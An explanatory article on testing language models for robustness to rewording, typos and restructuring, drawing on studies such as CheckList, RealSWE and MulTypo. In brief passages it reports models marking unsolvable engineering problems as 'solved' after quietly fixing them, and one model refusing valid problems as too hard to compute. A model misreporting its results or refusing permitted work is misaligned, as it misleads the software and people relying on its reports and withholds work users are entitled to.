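# Robustness to Paraphrase and Structural Perturbation as a Requirement for Deploying Language Models

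## What it means for a model to be robust to rewording and restructuring

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It is robust to rewording and restructuring if it does the same job however the user phrases or lays out the request. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft documents, write code and operate other software, and users word their requests in many different ways. Most tests, though, use only one clean wording of each question, so a good score shows that the model can do the task when asked in that way, but not whether it can when the request is worded or laid out differently.

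Suppose a company uses a language model for customer service. A customer writes: "Please cancel my subscription. I moved abroad last week. The account is under my work email." Four other customers want the same thing.

| Variant | Message |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Could you end my plan? I relocated to another country last week. My work email is the one on the account." |
| Typos | "Plese cancle my subscripton. I moved abroad last wek. The acount is under my work email." |
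| Pasted form | "Request: cancel subscription / Reason: moved abroad last week / Account: work email" |
| Reordered | "The account is under my work email. I moved abroad last week. Please cancel my subscription." |

Any human clerk would close the account whether a customer said "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan." In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this pair to argue that nobody should trust a system with real customers if it handles one phrasing and fails on the other.

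A prompt is all the text a model receives at once, which here means the company's standing instructions plus the customer's message. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one, so it may receive "cancle" as different tokens from "cancel". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a way to score the answers. Each underlying question is an item, and each wording or layout of it is a variant, so the original message and the table together make five variants of one item.

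Testers produce variants by perturbation, which means deliberately changing the input. A paraphrase is a rewording that asks for the same thing, while a structural perturbation changes the layout, order, format or division of the text but keeps its content. To decide whether two free-text answers are equivalent, testers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge. If the customer-service system can call other software to look up the account and close it, it is an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. An agent that misreads a message can take a wrong action as well as write a wrong sentence.

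### The requirement, stated formally

Write f for the system and x for a message. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, state the requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where T is any change that preserves the meaning. Read literally, the equals sign asks for too much. Nobody minds if one customer gets "Sure, that's done" and another gets "Your plan has ended", so long as both plans have in fact ended. A looser version is better:

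if x ~ x′, then f(x) ≈ f(x′)

Here x ~ x′ means that the two inputs call for the same answer and both contain the information needed to reach it, and ≈ means that the two outputs are equivalent for the task. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use nearly this form. They pick a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs, and score a pair 0 if R implies S and −1 if it does not. For paraphrases, both relations are sameness of meaning. (A pair of unrelated inputs scores 0 automatically, since the rule asks nothing of it.)

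The difficulty is in defining ≈, and the right definition depends on the task. For the cancellation agent, it is sensible to compare the company's records afterwards and check that the same account was closed on the same date with the same refund. In arithmetic, Faghih and colleagues count 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For brainstorming, the requirement mostly doesn't apply, because a brainstorming tool shouldn't give everyone the same ideas.

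The formula does not include the correct answer, so a tester can check relationships between outputs on unlabelled data, as Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*. The company could reword ten thousand old messages and count disagreements without first deciding the right reply to each.

The formula also covers every x′, and no one can list every way of asking for a cancellation. Testing can therefore find cases where a system breaks the requirement, but it cannot prove that the system always meets it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, likewise concede that their test sets can expose a model's errors around a given example but cannot confirm that there are none. For deployment, the useful measure is how often the system breaks the requirement on the messages it will receive.

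### Accuracy, chance and attackers

Robustness is not a substitute for accuracy. A system that answers all five customers with "please telephone us" is perfectly robust but useless. Pres and colleagues worry that training models for consistency alone could produce this behavior, since a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving overcautious replies.

Accuracy is not a substitute for robustness either, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual users get better or worse answers depending on how they word their questions. Faghih and colleagues put reworded questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when they took its most common result across wordings. The two results differed on 13.9% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The graders used three categories,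 and some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, so the share that flipped between right and wrong was smaller. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, but gains and losses can cancel out in the same way for any model.

Language models often give different answers to the same input, and this run-to-run variation is easy to mistake for sensitivity to wording. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund request on 3 of 5 attempts and denies it on the other 2. If that agent receives two wordings of the request, once each, the outcomes will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) even if the wording has no effect. An evaluator therefore has to know how often the answers differ on identical input before attributing a difference to the wording.

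Turning off a model's randomness only partly removes the variation between repeated runs. This is usually done by setting the temperature, which controls how freely the model picks among likely next tokens, to zero, so that the model should always take the top one. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever the provider allowed and still found only modest consistency across repeated runs. Computers round numbers, the order of additions affects the rounding, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Faghih and colleagues also relied on zero-randomness settings to rule out chance, so for the models they accessed through a provider's servers, a little of the disagreement they report may come from this remaining variation.

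Robustness to ordinary rewording is different from robustness to attack. An attacker can search for inputs that make a system misbehave and needs to find only one, while ordinary customers aren't searching for failures. If a system mishandles one wording in ten thousand, it will look fine to nearly all customers, but an attacker can find the failure with a script that tries ten thousand wordings. The two properties need different tests, and passing one is weak evidence of passing the other. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements for this reason, and this section likewise focuses on ordinary variation.

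### Changes that should change the answer

If one word of the original message is changed so that it reads "Please pause my subscription" and the system still closes the account, it has ignored the word that specifies what the customer wants. A system that ignored wording completely would satisfy the formula above, but it would fail to act on what customers ask for.

Pres and colleagues cover this case with a companion rule called equivariance, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), which means that a change g to the input should produce a matching change g′ in the output. For example, if a request says "pause" instead of "cancel", the model should pause the account instead of closing it.

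You cannot tell which rule applies from the size or type of an edit. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on models that judge whether two questions are duplicates. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are the same question, but "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" are different questions, even though the grammar changes in much the same way. RoBERTa, a widely used model at the time, got nearly every pair of both kinds wrong, despite scoring 91.3% on the standard benchmark.

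Later models have erred by ignoring edits that matter. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min", in 50 problems from the programming-practice site LeetCode. They ran the models' programs against the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed had solved the old problem. Only 54% failed, and the share that correctly followed the new wording was probably lower, because broken code fails those tests too. The models also kept passing about 85% of the time as the experimenters deleted more and more of the problem statement, provided the function's descriptive name stayed in. This apparent robustness is mostly a fault, because past a certain point the request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to know what the user wants, and the model should ask.

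Models seem to mishandle small changes in wording when the material is familiar. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday (his horse is called Friday). In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by changing the second Friday to Monday, and similarly altered 29 other riddles. Nine models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people answered 50.5% and 80.5% correctly. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the worse it did on the altered version. None of the models ran in an extended-reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to systems that do.

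The newest models can do much better than this, at least when the edit makes a problem impossible. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a single value or assumption changed so that no solution could exist. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30 impossible versions. Its successor Opus 5 rejected 23, and both the later Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30.

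Three recent models that fell short of a perfect score missed 12 flawed problems between them. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still marked the original as "solved". A human reader would notice the error, but software that reads only the status field would treat the original problem as solved, and agents often pass their results to software.

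One model in the same study, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the flawed problems and 14 of the valid ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the valid twins, those 10 rejections would have looked like an ability to spot flawed problems. The company in the subscription example likewise needs "end my plan" and "pause my plan" in the same test. Otherwise a system could score well by ignoring wording, if the test has only paraphrases, or by treating every change in wording as meaningful, if it has only meaningful edits.

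### From CheckList to testing with many prompts

The method comes from software engineering, where metamorphic testing checks whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs, even when nobody knows the correct output. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to language software with CheckList, a toolkit that includes invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and directional expectation tests, where it should change in a known way. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 5.6% and 10.4% of the predictions of three commercial sentiment classifiers. The same spring, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits that usually change the correct answer; performance fell by up to 25% on some of these sets. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defined consistency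 as invariance under meaning-preserving changes and found it poor across 328 paraphrased patterns for 38 kinds of fact. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) reported much the same for models fine-tuned on particular tasks. Once models began to take instructions in plain language, researchers started varying the instructions too. Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by as much as 76 points, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applied CheckList's ideas to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

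In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues made the fullest early case for changing how everyone tests models. Benchmarks then typically used one instruction template per task, a fixed instruction with gaps where the tester inserts each example. Mizrahi and colleagues generated about 5,000 paraphrased templates and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, covering about 6.5 million combinations of model and prompt. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's score by an average of 28 points and raised a closely related model's by 46. Rankings also changed. On one task, a model came first under one template and ninth under another with the same meaning.

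Some of their figures sound more dramatic than they are. In 15 of 25 tasks, they found two templates that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. But each task had at least 175 templates, which makes over 15,000 pairs, and each template ran on only 100 examples, so some pair was bound to disagree sharply. The broader test is more persuasive. In 21 of the 25 tasks, the choice of template made a statistically significant difference to performance. The models were small by present standards, so we can infer little about current systems from the sizes of these effects, but the objection to ranking models on one wording does not depend on those sizes.

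Mizrahi and colleagues varied the instruction and kept the example inside it fixed. In a deployed system, the company writes the instruction and can try fifty versions and keep the best. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that developers building a specific application compare models using each model's best template. But the customer writes the rest of the prompt, so the company can't choose whether a request says "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

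## How requests in real use differ from test questions

A company has to know how people write to its system before it can test the system on the wordings it will meet. The best public evidence comes from chat logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million ChatGPT conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who received free access and agreed to have their conversations published. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents.

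Neither log is a fair sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues put their chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models, so their log probably has too many technical users. The chatbot required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to stay anonymous (automatic filters flagged about 10% of user turns as toxic). SWE-chat covers only developers who installed a particular logging tool and worked on public code, and about 16% of its sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. It also omits sessions in which the developer discarded everything the agent produced. Neither log would include messages from a patient writing to a clinic through its website or an employee using an in-house assistant.

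### Typing errors, tone and language

People make a lot of mistakes when they type to a chatbot. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and a similar log with conversations in which language models played the user in the same tasks. An automatic grammar checker found an error rate about four and a half times as high in the real messages as in those from GPT-4o-mini playing "a human user", although GPT-5.2 with the same instruction made slightly more errors than the real people did. All the general-purpose models wrote more than real users and volunteered more personal background. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation over about seven messages, or roughly 21 words each, while these models wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation. A company that tests its service on simulated customers is therefore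 likely to underestimate how hard real requests are to handle.

Developers make typing errors too, and an error in a company's standing instructions is sent with every customer's request. *PromptSet* (2024) is a collection of prompts that programmers had written into their software. About one in eight of these prompts appear to contain a typo, based on a spell-checker's results corrected by a hand check of 200 suspected errors. Many also end with stray spaces or line breaks.

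How casually people write depends on the setting. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), real users wrote formally about as often as informally, and their tone was mostly neutral, while simulated users were always polite. Of the coding requests discussed below, 87% were casual.

People also write differently to a machine than to a person. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a language model rate messages from service conversations on a five-point scale. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots, but did not differ significantly in informativeness or clarity. So if our subscription company builds its test from ten thousand old messages to human clerks, the test messages will be about as informative as the ones customers send to a chatbot, but slightly more polite and grammatical.

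Second-language writing is harder to count, because WildChat has no label for a writer's first language or dialect. It may be common, since English made up 53% of WildChat's turns, but only about 27% of its users' internet addresses were in the United States, Britain or Canada. This comparison is rough, because some users write far more than others and other countries also have native English speakers. Users also mix languages within a message. One asked in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", with only that word in English.

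WildChat's users typed their requests, so the log contains little evidence about speech-recognition errors. These differ from typos because a speech recognizer outputs correctly spelled words. It might transcribe "I moved abroad last week" as "I moved a board last week", and a spell-checker would not catch the error. Zhang and Yu note that earlier studies disagree about how much noisy input, including speech-recognition errors, harms language models.

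### Pasted material and text that software inserts

Many messages contain text that the user didn't write. Someone types "Summarize this:" and pastes an article, or asks "why does this fail?" and pastes two hundred lines of an error log. For *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used a version of WildChat that separates the request from the generic phrases around it and from this supporting context. They left the context out of their analysis because it varied too much.

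Message lengths give some idea of how much real requests vary. WildChat prompts averaged 296 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 1,600, so a few enormous messages must be pulling up the average. Prompts in Alpaca, a widely used set written by a language model, averaged 20 tokens, with a standard deviation of 15. A test made of prompts like Alpaca's would hardly ever include a pasted table that had lost its column borders, or a question that came after a long log.

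Software can also write the entire "user" message. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) found this when they built *RealSWE*, a study of realistic coding requests, from an early version of SWE-chat. They started with 1,589 opening requests to write or debug code and discarded 871. A language model had written 542 of those, and other tools had inserted or wrapped another 273. Nearly all of the 542 came from a single feature in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that drafts a plan and then submits it as a new request. One product update could therefore change a large part of what a coding agent receives, even if users' habits stayed the same.

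Agents read still more text from software. SWE-chat contains 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine calls per prompt, and tool output usually goes back into the agent's input. A customer-service agent also receives text from software when it looks up an account record or retrieves a page of company policy. If the supplier of the account software renames a field or changes the date format, the agent's input changes even if the customer's message is the same.

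### Missing information

Users often leave out information the system needs. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) call a request underspecified if P(θ | q), the probability of each user goal θ given the request q, is spread over more than one goal. Nearly every request fits this definition, so they also graded how much the missing information matters. A request is critically underspecified if it is difficult to answer well without that information. One example is "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car", which doesn't say which city, when or for how long.

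A language model judged more than 23% of 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced dataset, to be critically underspecified. Because a model did the grading and the requests were not logged from people trying to get things done, the figure is better evidence that the problem is common than an estimate of how often it will arise in a particular product. Herlihy and colleagues suspected that novices would leave out more, since many OpenAssistant contributors had experience with prompting.

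People often leave out details that seem too obvious to mention. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming Tasks* (2026) looked at students who had to describe a small program in plain language so that a model could write it. When the first attempt failed, the students had most often forgotten to give the type of result the program should return or the names of its inputs. Students who left out one of these details tended to leave out others too.

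An underspecified request is different from an open-ended one. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) explain in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that "Recommend me a good book" is underspecified because the answer depends on the reader's age, interests and language. "Write a poem about AI" is open-ended because it has an unlimited number of good answers, but it isn't missing any information. A clarifying question would help with the book request but would mostly waste time with the poem.

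### RealSWE: separating style from content

Real requests are usually less formal and less complete than test questions, so if a model does worse on them, it isn't obvious which difference caused the drop. Kim and colleagues separated the two. They compared the 718 requests that people had written themselves with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, the standard test for coding agents. In each SWE-bench problem, the agent gets the code of a real open-source project and a written report of something to fix or add, and software tests check whether its change works.

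Kim and colleagues divided the content of a bug report into five types: the problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the fault, the computing environment, and anything else. For a request to add a feature, the types were the feature itself, the motivation for it, and anything else. In 88% of the real requests, the user gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with extras such as a link or a date. That was true of just 7% of the benchmark problems. The gap was wide for every other kind of information:

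| Information included | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behavior (bug reports) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bug reports) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Computing environment (bug reports) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The style differed about as much. 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. About half of the real requests were commands, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", while 89% of the benchmark problems were statements.

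These figures cover only the first message of each session, so they make real users look less informative than they are. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of all prompts, and they commonly pushed back by supplying information the agent had lacked. Still, an agent that starts work on the first message has to rely on what the user included in it.

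To measure the effect on performance, Kim and colleagues turned benchmark problems into families of variants. All the variants in a family share the same code, the same underlying task and the same tests. They built the families as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, classified each problem as a bug report or a feature request. It also removed leftover headings from the project's reporting form.
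2. The model assigned each sentence to one of the types of information, without rewriting it.
3. Kim and colleagues kept only problems that had every type, because they could not remove what was never there. This left 403, including 101 bug reports for which they took the missing environment details from the test machine's own settings.
4. GPT-5.4 rewrote the text in the usual style of real requests (casual, confident commands) while leaving code, error messages and file names alone.
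5. A second model checked the sorting and the rewriting. It rejected 22 problems, which left 381 families: 192 bug reports and 189 feature requests.

Two people also checked samples from each stage, and the second model's verdicts agreed with theirs at least 97% of the time. The remaining problems were harder than the discarded ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model tested, solved 53.9% of the remaining problems in their original form, compared with 63.0% of the discarded ones.

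For the main test, Kim and colleagues picked one variant per family. Each was in the casual style and contained either the problem alone or the problem plus extras, in about the proportions found in SWE-chat. Seven models attempted every task three times in both the original and the realistic form. All seven did worse on the realistic form, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and the weakest model, MiniMax M3, fell from 34.1% to 30.1%. Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on feature requests. The realistic set is slightly less detailed than real requests are, because it leaves out the 12% that contained more information.

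The ranking also changed a little. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. The two were only half a point apart on the realistic requests, so I would not call MiMo the better model. But a buyer who relied on the original scores would have paid more for no clear benefit.

Kim and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, using four of the seven models. When they rewrote the problems in a casual style but kept all the information, the average solve rate didn't change for bug reports and fell by 1.8 points for feature requests. None of the eight comparisons (four models, two kinds of task) was statistically significant. They then kept the casual style and removed information. For bug reports, removing the steps to reproduce, the environment and the extras lowered the solve rate by only 1.8 points in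 total. This left the problem and the desired behavior, and removing the desired behavior lowered the rate by another 8.0 points, a significant loss for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the rate by 3.4 points on average, but the loss was significant for only one model.

This is good evidence that missing content explains most of the drop, but weaker evidence that style is harmless, because the uncertainty around each comparison was several points wide. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the plausible change ranged from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6. These are also net changes. As with GPT-4.1's answers to reworded factual questions, a model could start solving some tasks and fail others it used to solve while its total stays the same.

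Some of the 8 points may also come from the tests rather than the agents. Problems in SWE-bench Pro, the harder of the two versions, come with a list of requirements that states the behavior the tests will check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem text before sorting it. Cutting the description of the desired behavior could therefore remove details that no programmer could have guessed, and an agent that made a different but sensible choice would fail.

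The study did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which might be better at inferring what a user wants from the surrounding code. The results for the seven models tested show no sign that stronger models do this better, since the stronger ones lost more points than the weakest and all seven lost a similar fraction of their original score, between 10% and 16%.

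Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already tried to make the same benchmark more realistic in *Saving SWE-Bench* by rewriting its problems to follow patterns they had seen in real developers' requests. Kim and colleagues point out that this rewriting changed several properties of each problem at once. That is a reasonable way to estimate how an agent will do on realistic requests overall, but if the score falls, nobody can tell whether a casual tone or a missing fact was responsible. A developer would need to respond differently to each.

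### When the answer should stay the same

If a casual rewording of a bug report keeps all the facts, the robustness requirement applies, and a system should fix the bug from either version. The requirement may not apply if the rewording leaves out the desired behavior. The system might then do better to ask about it, or to make a sensible guess and tell the user what it assumed.

Suppose a customer writes only "Please cancel." If the customer has logged in and has one subscription, the account record in the prompt supplies the missing details, and the system should treat the message like a longer request that states them. If the customer is anonymous or has three subscriptions, the system should ask which one they mean. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on everything the model receives, not just the user's words.

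Coding agents can often infer what a request leaves out from the code itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 56.6% of the bugs when given both the problem and the desired behavior, and 48.1% when given only the problem. An agent that always asked for the desired behavior would therefore mostly be asking about things it could have worked out. Current agents seem more likely to ask too little. In the SWE-chat sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, although nobody has counted how many turns called for it.

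Testers should score reworded messages separately from messages that have lost a necessary fact. If a test set mixes the two, a system that cancels a subscription when the message identifies the account, and asks for the account when it doesn't, will look less consistent than a system that guesses whenever the account is missing.

### The input mix

How often a deployed system fails depends on what it receives as well as on how it handles each kind of input. The kinds of input and the share of each make up its input mix. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the messages and the system fails on a fraction fₖ of them, then

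overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Suppose 70% of the subscription company's messages are clean, 20% have typos and 10% contain a pasted form, and the system fails on 1%, 2% and 10% of them respectively. (I made these numbers up.) The overall failure rate is 0.7% + 0.4% + 1.0% = 2.1%, about double what a test with only clean messages would show. Nearly half of the failures come from the pasted forms. If half of the messages contained a pasted form, failures on those alone would amount to 5% of all messages.

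These shares vary so much between settings that the company has to measure them on its own traffic. Before launch it has none, and the substitutes are biased. Messages to human clerks are too polite, and simulated customers usually say too much.

Messages from the same user are also not independent draws from the mix. Zhu and colleagues followed 7,955 WildChat users over about 140,000 conversations and found that people settle on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. Phrases from a user's early conversations came back 5 to 50 times more often than they otherwise would have. A phrasing that the system mishandles will therefore tend to harm the same people repeatedly. If 1% of customers habitually use it, the average failure rate may look fine while the system fails those customers almost every time. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting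 with new phrasings again, so a company that upgrades its model may also change the mix of phrasings its customers use.

User complaints are a poor guide to which inputs cause failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 examine 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign of a problem, partly because most users sent only one message and had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were silent. Newer models failed much less often when given 2,000 of the single-message requests. Most of their failures were still silent, but that is to be expected when the user sends only one message. Even if only half of failures are silent, a company that reviews only the conversations in which customers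 complain will miss that half, and it has no reason to think that the failures it sees involve the same kinds of input.

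## How reworded and restructured test inputs are made

Once the subscription company knows roughly what its customers send, it needs test messages that resemble them. It can't just copy messages from its logs, because customers who word things differently usually want different things too. If the system handles one message and fails on another, the second request may simply have been harder. To isolate the effect of wording or layout, testers start from one item and produce variants of it. The usual procedure has five steps:

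1. Choose the items. Each one needs a known correct outcome, such as "this account closes on this date", that will hold for all its variants.
2. Choose the part of the prompt to change. It could be the company's instruction, the customer's question, a list of options, the background documents or the description of a tool.
3. Apply an operation to that part, such as adding typos or reordering sentences, and leave everything else alone.
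4. Remove duplicates, since an operation can leave a short message unchanged and two operations can produce the same text.
5. Label each variant with its original item and the operation that produced it.

The labels let a tester compare answers item by item, which average scores alone don't allow.

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, carried out the last two steps. Each problem lists rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 in some order and asks for a result such as G(F(3)). Tao applied the same 50 distinct orders, the original and 49 random ones, to each of 100 problems. Each of the 5,000 prompts therefore has a problem number and an order number, so a tester can see whether a failure comes from a hard problem, an awkward order, or one particular combination.

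Software can do much of this work. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that splits a prompt into four parts: the instruction, the format (labels such as "Q:" and "A:"), the demonstrations (worked examples that show the model what to do) and the content of the item itself. The tester chooses which operations to apply to each part. The tool can paraphrase the instruction, add related but irrelevant text to the content, swap or reorder the demonstrations, and change spacing, casing or punctuation anywhere. Three versions of each part would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 prompts per item, so the tool can draw a random selection instead.

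Splitting the prompt also lets a tester change one part at a time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, editing the demonstrations made Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy vary widely, but it had almost no effect on the other tasks tested. A company therefore can't rely on results from someone else's task to tell which part of its own prompt matters most.

When Habba and colleagues varied several parts of the prompt together, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 20% to 50%, but each score came from only 50 questions. If a model guessed anew on every question in each of 25 variants, with a 35% chance of being right, its scores would typically span about 26 points. The result is good evidence that the model's answers were unstable, but it only weakly supports the claim that some prompts were better than others.

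### Changing the wording

Typo generators are the simplest tools for changing the wording. For *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) picked 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question at random and altered, doubled or dropped a letter in each. The results can contain more typos than most people make, as in "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes".

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a generator that imitates the way people mistype. It replaces a letter with a neighbor on the keyboard, inserts an extra letter, drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands, because such slips usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. People make more errors in longer words, so MulTypo picks each word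 with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. It places errors more often toward the middle or end of the word.

The customer's message ("Please cancel my subscription. I moved abroad last week. The account is under my work email.") has 16 words. At a typo rate of 10%, MulTypo would add two errors, since 1.6 rounds to 2. It weights each word by the square root of its length, so for the first error it would be about two and a half times as likely to pick "subscription" (√12 ≈ 3.5) as "my" (√2 ≈ 1.4). It then halves the weight of the word it has changed, which makes a second error in that word less likely.

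On average, English-speaking raters judged 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 from a simpler program that made the same four kinds of error without regard to the keyboard. Models also performed better on the realistic typos, perhaps because their training data contained similar ones. A test with purely random typos may therefore underestimate how well a system would perform in use.

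MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a changed digit can change the right answer. But customers do mistype account numbers, so a separate test is needed to check that the system asks about an account it can't find. Typos in other words can also change the meaning, as when swapping two letters turns "form" into "from". Typo generators don't produce abbreviations, missing punctuation, or the correctly spelled but wrong words that speech recognizers output.

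Synonym substitution changes the words but keeps the sentence structure. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms and list every substitution, which makes the changes easy to audit. They told the model to leave specialist terms alone, but it sometimes replaced them anyway. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Since "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, the new question is harder for anyone who learned the theory by name.

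Across 23 models, these substitutions lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by an average of 7.7 points, while changes to the grammar lowered it by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure. But damaged questions probably account for some of the difference. On a reading test where they kept the answer phrase in the passage unchanged, the two kinds of change lowered the score by similar amounts, 3.4 and 2.7 points.

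To change the grammar, they first ran a parser, a program that labels the subject, verb and object of each sentence. A rule then checked whether a given transformation could apply, and a language model rewrote the sentence. The rule for turning an active sentence into a passive one has four conditions:

- The sentence has a noun or pronoun as its subject.
- It has a direct object, because the object becomes the new subject.
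- The subject is not "it", which rules out results like "An hour was taken by it".
- The main verb is not "have", which rules out "Two accounts are had by me".

"Your app charged my card twice" meets all four conditions and becomes "My card was charged twice by your app". None of the three sentences in the cancellation message qualifies. "Please cancel my subscription" has no stated subject, and the other two have no direct object. Some of the seven other transformations work on commands, such as changing "Send me a receipt" to "Send a receipt to me". But a tester who relied on grammar rules would still leave many short commands unchanged, and about half of the real coding requests in RealSWE were commands.

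A rewrite can also meet all four conditions and still change the meaning. For example, "Everyone in my family uses one account" could mean that each person has an account, while "One account is used by everyone in my family" suggests that they share one.

Back-translation changes a message's words and grammar together by machine-translating it into another language, such as German, and then back into English. "Please cancel my subscription" might return as "Please terminate my subscription". The method takes little effort and needs no grammar rules. But a good translator often returns a short request unchanged, and a poor one may lose a product name or an idiom. Back-translation also tends to correct typos and slang, which makes it a poor source of casual messages.

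Asking a language model to rewrite the message is the most flexible method. Mizrahi and colleagues used it to produce thousands of versions of their instruction templates. Two people checked 100 of the paraphrases that Habba and colleagues had generated and found that 96% kept the original meaning. The failures included changing "sentiment" to the vaguer "emotional tone" and dropping an opening line that told the model it was an expert.

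Such a check doesn't show whether the paraphrases resemble what people write. A customer might type "cancel my sub pls, moved abroad, its on my work email", but a model that rewrites this will probably return full, correctly spelled sentences. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) suggest that model-written paraphrases may even make questions easier by standardizing the language. Testers can reduce this problem by asking the model for a particular style or showing it real messages to imitate. Otherwise they may conclude that a system is robust to rewording when they have tested it only on tidy paraphrases.

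People can also write variants, and they are better at noticing when a change would alter the answer. The time this takes limits the number of items. For the multi-turn tests described below, researchers spent one to four hours per task checking and editing 90 to 120 instructions, even though a model had written the first drafts.

A tester can also search for the most harmful variants by generating many, running the system on each and keeping the ones it fails. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a search was combined with human rewriting to make R-GSM, a set of 220 school math problems with reordered sentences. A program tried different orders until a model gave a wrong answer. The researchers could then use that order to guide their own rewriting, if it left the correct answer unchanged.

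In one of the problems, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money, and changes it all into $5 bills. The correct answer is 240 bills. The reordered version mentions the loss in the last sentence before the question, but still says that it happened on the way home. Every model tested got this version wrong. In the wrong answer that Chen and colleagues print, the model subtracted the 10 lost bills at the end and got 290.

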